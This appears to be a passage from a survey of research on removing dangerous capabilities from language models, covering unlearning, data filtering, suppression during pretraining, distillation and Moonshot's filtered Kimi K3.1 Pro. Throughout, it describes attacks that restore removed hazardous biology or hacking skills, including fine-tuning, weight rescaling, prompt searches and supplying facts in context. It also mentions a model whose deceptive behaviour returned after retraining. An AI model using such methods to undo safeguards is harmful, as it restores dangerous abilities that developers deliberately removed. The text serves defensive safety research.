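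The number format in which a model is saved can change the effect of retraining. Developers often train in 32-bit precision and release weights in a 16-bit format, bf16, which rounds away any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, retrained a model that had unlearned the programming language Perl. With eight examples and a very low learning rate, 82% of the recovered ability was lost in the 16-bit version. At ten times that rate or more, almost all of it remained, so rounding is not a defense against retraining. Rounding can also undo part of the unlearning. In two runs, training made the code being unlearned much less likely, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies.

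Recovery can also be sudden. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model that was still deceptive in only 2% to 3% of test answers after retraining on ten deceptive examples, but in 88% after retraining on 25. Testing the edit with only ten examples would have made it look durable.

### Edits that take longer to undo

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why retraining reverses most edits so quickly in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They measured Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change along the minor directions.

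Their approximate theory gives the recovered share along a direction with variance σ² after T steps of retraining as

1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

for some constant c. If retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, then along a direction with a hundredth of the variance it has reversed only about 2%. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the edit into the minor ones.

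They tested this with the T and V design of Deeb and Roger. The table shows accuracy on hazardous questions about computer security, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU in minor directions | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking with filtered gradients | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
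| The same in minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MLP Breaking trains the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original values, and the filter, a technique from earlier work, removes dominant directions from each weight update. MLP Breaking barely helped RMU by itself, so much of the durability comes from the filter. With both, the model scored only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing and lost almost no general knowledge. These are some of the best results so far for removing facts, but they come from multiple-choice questions, and the comparison does not include a model that never learned the material.

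Skills have proved harder to remove. Proud and Fram tried to make Qwen3-8B unable to program in Perl without harming its Python or Bash. When they applied RMU to a single layer, all five runs reached the target without measurable damage to the other languages. Retraining on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance in every run. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language, even to a model that knows two similar ones, so the edits had left most of the skill in place.

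Editing all 36 layers was hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 46% to 11% within six training steps. In several others, its Bash performance declined before its Perl performance had fallen far enough. Proud and Fram concluded in November 2026 that none of the methods they tested was both selective and durable.

### Is resistance to retraining a fair standard?

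It seems odd to require that an edited model be unable to relearn a removed behavior, because any skill can be taught again. Even a model that had never learned to rhyme would fail this test, since it could be trained to rhyme.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) sharpens this objection with a constructed example. A model computes fixed features of a question and multiplies them by a matrix of weights. If the developer sets the matrix to zero, the output is the same for every question and carries no information about the answers. But the gradient of the output with respect to the weights depends only on the features, which are intact, and in one version of the example a single gradient step restores the right answers. A defender of relearning tests could reply that the features were always part of the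 execution mechanism, and that retraining revealed this when measuring the output did not.

They also found that multiplying a model's attention queries by some number and dividing its keys by the same number leaves every output unchanged but changes how far each gradient step moves the model. In one model with 6.9 billion parameters, this rescaling alone increased the number of updates fine-tuning needed to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions from 125 to 225. The speed of recovery therefore depends partly on how the weights are scaled, and an attacker can easily rescale them. Doing so might also shorten the delay that Xiao and colleagues get from minor directions.

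Resistance to retraining may also be unnecessary when a company keeps the weights. The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) does not withstand full fine-tuning. But the company can save the change that unlearning made to the weights and reapply it after a customer fine-tunes the model, which keeps accuracy on hazardous questions low.

Retraining is a useful test even for models whose weights nobody outside the company will touch, because it shows what a prompt might one day bring out. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the best prompt-based attack on each unlearned model raised accuracy on hazardous biology to between 27% and 39%. Fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps and took less computation than the best prompt searches. Models more vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts. According to *PrivUn* (2026), standard benchmarks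 such as TOFU and WMDP test only against people who read a model's outputs, so they would miss these weaknesses.

Any skill can be taught again, so no edit can be expected to withstand unlimited retraining. It is still fair to ask that an edited model need about as much retraining as a model that never learned the behavior, provided that the tester uses the best attack available on each, including rescaling the weights. The objection that skills can be retaught hardly applies to independent facts, because training a model on other dates does not teach it when the World Health Organization began.

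Passing the relative test does not make a model safe to release, however. If a model without the skill could learn it in an afternoon, even perfect removal delays the skill's return by only an afternoon. Proud and Fram state the practical goal as making recovery as difficult as possible without destroying useful skills nearby. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) goes beyond removal and tries to stop new data from teaching a capability at all, which is a reasonable aim for dangerous skills.

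### What an evaluation should report

Testers should first report how often the behavior occurs under ordinary sampling and how many samples they took. If none of 1,000 answers shows the behavior, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence, the limit is about three divided by the number of samples). For a fixed text, testers can calculate the probability that the model produces it instead of sampling. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Khatua and colleagues give a model 100 characters of a song or book and multiply the probabilities of the tokens that make up the next 100. They count the passage as extractable if the result is at least 0.001.

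That test supplies the opening, so it measures what the model does after being forced to start, and the report should list the result separately from the rate on plain requests. For longer behaviors, the tester should vary the length of the forced opening, count how often the model stops partway through, and repeat the test with refusal disabled. Jha and colleagues also run their test on works that nobody asked to have removed. With one way of choosing the forget set, the number of extractable passages fell by an average of 21.4% for the requested works and 23.4% for the others across six models.

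Researchers testing an edited model should vary the wording and answer format of their cues, include contexts that resemble the training data, and report the worst result beside the average. Proud and Fram applied RMU deep in two Qwen3 models to remove geography facts. The models then ranked the true completion first only 47% to 60% of the time, but when asked to judge each candidate with yes or no, they favored the true one every time. A format can also make a model appear to know more than it does. With the optimized prompt that Feng and colleagues studied, accuracy on hazardous biology was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the answer letters and 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer.

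The recovery curve should show performance after retraining on different numbers of examples, such as 0, 10, 25, 50 and several hundred, for the edited model, the original and a control that never learned the behavior. For each number, the tester should take the best result over a range of learning rates and training steps, measure it on the weights in the format users will download, and check that the model can still do other things. *TamperBench* (2026) makes results easier to compare by providing common settings for nine kinds of tampering, which it applies to 21 open models.

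Researchers who report a retraining test also have to say where the retraining data came from. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made a model unlearn the faces of three celebrities, then tested it with contextual hints and with retraining, either on more pictures of the same people or on different data. The original model generated the answers for both retraining sets, so the pictures of the three celebrities came with their names. Recovery after retraining on those pictures could therefore be new learning, and measuring how much of it was would require the same retraining on a model that had never connected the faces with the names.

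Training a control model that never saw the relevant data takes little compute when the experiment uses invented birthdays or small image classifiers. For a skill that a language model learned in pretraining, the control is a second language model trained without the data that taught the skill.

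## Models trained without the skill

Several groups have trained such models to find out whether a developer can stop an execution mechanism from forming during training, so that an attacker has nothing to recover. They usually did not intend the models as controls.

### Filtering out documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biological threats. Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which checked whether they covered the dangerous topics. Over 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version of the filter had no classifier and removed every document the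 blocklist caught, between 8% and 10% of the total.

The filtered models had little of the hazardous biology knowledge that WMDP tests. When they rated each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities.

In a test that fine-tuned models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden topics, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text no longer resemble the original ones. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. This is good evidence that the filtered models lack the skill, since fine-tuning on harmless text often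 restores suppressed knowledge.

One attack, which altered the filtered models' activations directly, did raise their multiple-choice scores, but it failed when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it exploited shortcuts in the test, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, which often raised the scores instead of lowering them, perhaps for the same reason.

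The full retraining attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the compute required would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than compute. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

### Filtering out tokens

Filtering whole documents is crude, because if an article about farming contains two sentences on vaccines, the developer has to either discard the article or keep the sentences. Even short passages can matter. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from brief quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject.

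Researchers filtered medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but received no training signal for predicting them. In a stricter version, the researchers replaced those tokens with a placeholder. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as the models grew. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology but not noticeably worse in other subjects.

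The filtered model's answers to health questions show the effect of a missing execution mechanism. The model still began to give medical answers, but they were poor, and in one it described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Another model, acting as judge, rated its answers at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. Similarly, the third team's rhyming model still starts verses but rarely rhymes well.

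Developers can still train a model that lacks a skill to refuse requests for it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model with placeholders refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered model learns to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. That would allow only coarse control, and their filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

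Rathi and Radford's retraining results are less one-sided than those in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as a model unlearned with RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference between the two papers. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its style and vocabulary, which probably takes much less text than learning the facts needed to answer quiz questions.

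### Suppression during pretraining

No filter catches everything, and a model can also infer some medicine from the biology that remains. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether developers could counteract this learning during training. They removed the most medical documents, 20% of all tokens, from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

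Their measure of resistance is the number of tokens of PubMed text, from biomedical papers, on which an attacker must fine-tune a model before it predicts unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained without any filtering. The attacker uses whichever learning rate and schedule gets there fastest. At every model size, DETER more than doubled this number compared with filtering alone and with RMU applied to the filtered model afterwards:

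| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

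At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering. The amounts are still small, since 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of twenty books and about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with almost 150 times as much text.

Stronger suppression makes a model harder to retrain but also worse at predicting ordinary text. Glarou and Jaggi varied the strength and found that, for the same loss of general ability, larger models took more fine-tuning to regain the skill. Beyond a certain strength, further suppression quickly increased the general damage but added hardly any resistance to retraining. At the smallest model size, DETER also raised the loss on biology questions by 1.01 over the unfiltered model, compared with 0.49 for filtering alone. At the largest, the increases were 0.59 and 0.44, though Glarou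 and Jaggi used weaker suppression there.

Gradient ascent works here even though it often ruins a finished model. During pretraining, 50 ordinary steps follow each ascent step and can repair general damage. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six gentler objectives in their smallest model, and it gave the best trade-off.

A high loss can be misleading. An optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When the two shared averages, the model looked far worse at medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of that extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing the averages also did much more damage to biology.

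DETER is also hard to classify, because its models took longer to retrain than models trained with filtering alone, the kind of control that normally represents complete removal. Suppression may have removed medical knowledge that the filter missed. It may also have made the network slower to learn medicine, much as the rescaling by Rosati and colleagues did without changing any output. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question open. Their result is also narrower than it appears in the table, because on medical exam questions DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks.

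### Copying a model into a fresh one

Unlike filtering and suppression during pretraining, distillation might help a developer who has already trained a model. It trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with an idealized test. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division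 while keeping addition and subtraction.

The gradient explains the difference. A student's loss depends only on how far its outputs are from the teacher's. The bilingual model could reduce this loss by keeping its Korean machinery from affecting the output, and once the outputs matched, the gradient was zero even if that machinery remained. A network with random weights has no such machinery, and training it to match a teacher that shows no Korean produces no gradient toward building any.

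In practice no ideal teacher exists, so Lee and colleagues used models that had undergone unlearning. One of their methods trained the teacher to give nearly equal probability to every token on Korean text. Students of these teachers also relearned much more slowly than the teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Weaker unlearning in the teacher made the student less resistant to relearning. This happened in arithmetic with RMU, which left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems, compared with 1.3% for the equal-probability method.

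The teacher must therefore fail at the behavior even when the text has already begun it. The rhyming model's entry probability fell to 0.03, but its success after entry stayed at 0.80. If the distillation text includes poems, this teacher's predictions in the middle of a verse will still favor good rhymes, and the student will learn them. Even if the student is trained only on the teacher's own answers, 3% of them will be verse. Distilling a model that has only learned to refuse could pass the skill on, depending on what text the developer uses.

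Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

The student starts as a copy of the teacher when α is 0, and as a freshly initialized network when α and β are both 1. Larger values of α made the student more resistant to relearning the skill, but repairing it took more compute. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires labels for all of it.

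Results on a real pretrained model were more modest. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B to remove hazardous biology and computer security knowledge, shrinking every weight by a quarter and adding no noise. The model resisted retraining better than it did after unlearning alone, but its score on general knowledge was 4.88% lower on average, and other robust methods had similar trade-offs. They had repaired the model with text amounting to only 0.015% of its original training data, so a developer with more compute might lose less. English and Korean are also much easier to separate than hazardous and ordinary biology.

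### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a limited form of filtering on one of the strongest open models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on its test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version, trained without material related to cyberattacks, solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

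In the test that *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. The programs included the Linux kernel.

Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking skill grew with more training after pretraining, although it had not set out to teach hacking. The company traced the growth to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed this material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

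The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 remained. The removal was a weaker intervention than those of O'Brien and colleagues or Rathi and Radford, because the base model stayed the same. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so anything K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was already in the weights. The comparison doesn't measure how quickly an attacker could restore the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning.

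The removal may have been enough by Moonshot's own standard. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, which the unfiltered Kimi would have beaten but the released version did not. Because the standard limits how much an open release adds to what attackers already have, it still allows a model that can hack very well.

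K3's lower score might have come from an accidental form of distillation. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such answers would contain little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for it. K3 could then have copied the general skills without the exploits. This is a conjecture about an alleged practice, and K3 did have some hacking ability. According to NIST, the US standards agency, it scored 32% on a different test, ExploitBench, and outperformed the most cyber-capable open model as of June 2026. If the conjecture is right, the jump to 81% shows that a missing skill gives little protection when further training on neighboring skills can supply it.

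### Skills made of other skills

Filtering worked much better on medicine and hazardous biology than on hacking. The late start explains some of this, but the skills also differ. Someone who has never read which drug treats a rare disease usually can't deduce it. Exploiting a software flaw involves reading code, working out what it does with memory, trying something and studying the error. Ordinary programming teaches all of these skills, so a developer who wants a good coding model can't leave them out.

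If a developer removed every poem from a model's training data, the model would still learn from dictionaries and spelling which words sound alike, and from prose how to build a sentence. It might never start a verse unprompted, but it could probably write two lines that end in the same sound if asked.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what the model can work out for itself. Suppose a task needs general skill, which succeeds with probability g, and one piece of specialist knowledge. The model remembers that piece with probability k, and if it doesn't, it can find it or work it out with probability w. Then

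P(success) = g × (k + (1 − k) × w)

Suppose g is 0.95 and filtering lowers k from 0.90 to zero. If w is 0.10, as it might be for an obscure medical fact, success falls from 86% to 9.5%. If w is 0.85, success falls only from 94% to 81%. These numbers are invented, but Moonshot's test does help the model make up for missing knowledge by supplying the source code and a hint and allowing three attempts.

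This complicates the finding that filtering becomes more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford measured how well models predict medical text, and Glarou and Jaggi measured how much text it takes to restore that ability. Neither measure lets the model look something up or reason at length. If more capable models are also better at working things out, w rises, and filtering could do less to prevent a dangerous task even as it leaves a larger gap in what the model remembers.

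Filtering also does little against tendencies, such as a readiness to insult people or comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not on behavior that doesn't require such knowledge. An insult takes only ordinary vocabulary and a reason to use it. In the formula, the task needs no specialist piece, so a model trained without examples of insults can still produce them.

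Pruning had nearly the opposite strengths. It impaired many kinds of harmful answers at once but could not cleanly remove facts. A developer who wants to do both might need both methods.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Even where filtering works best, a user can put the missing facts into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. The models lacked the facts but could still read a passage and apply it, and no biology filter would remove that ability.

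Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented this, since it disrupts the processing of hazardous text whatever its source. But circuit breaking comes after pretraining and is easy to undo. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, all of the defenses failed.

A model adds little risk by repeating an answer from a paper the user has already found. The risk is greater when the user can find the papers but can't understand or combine them, because a general model with no special training in the subject may do that well.

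The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train its model without the sensitive biology and give trusted users access to a database of that material. The model could then use the database to help a vaccine researcher, while other customers would have to find the material themselves.
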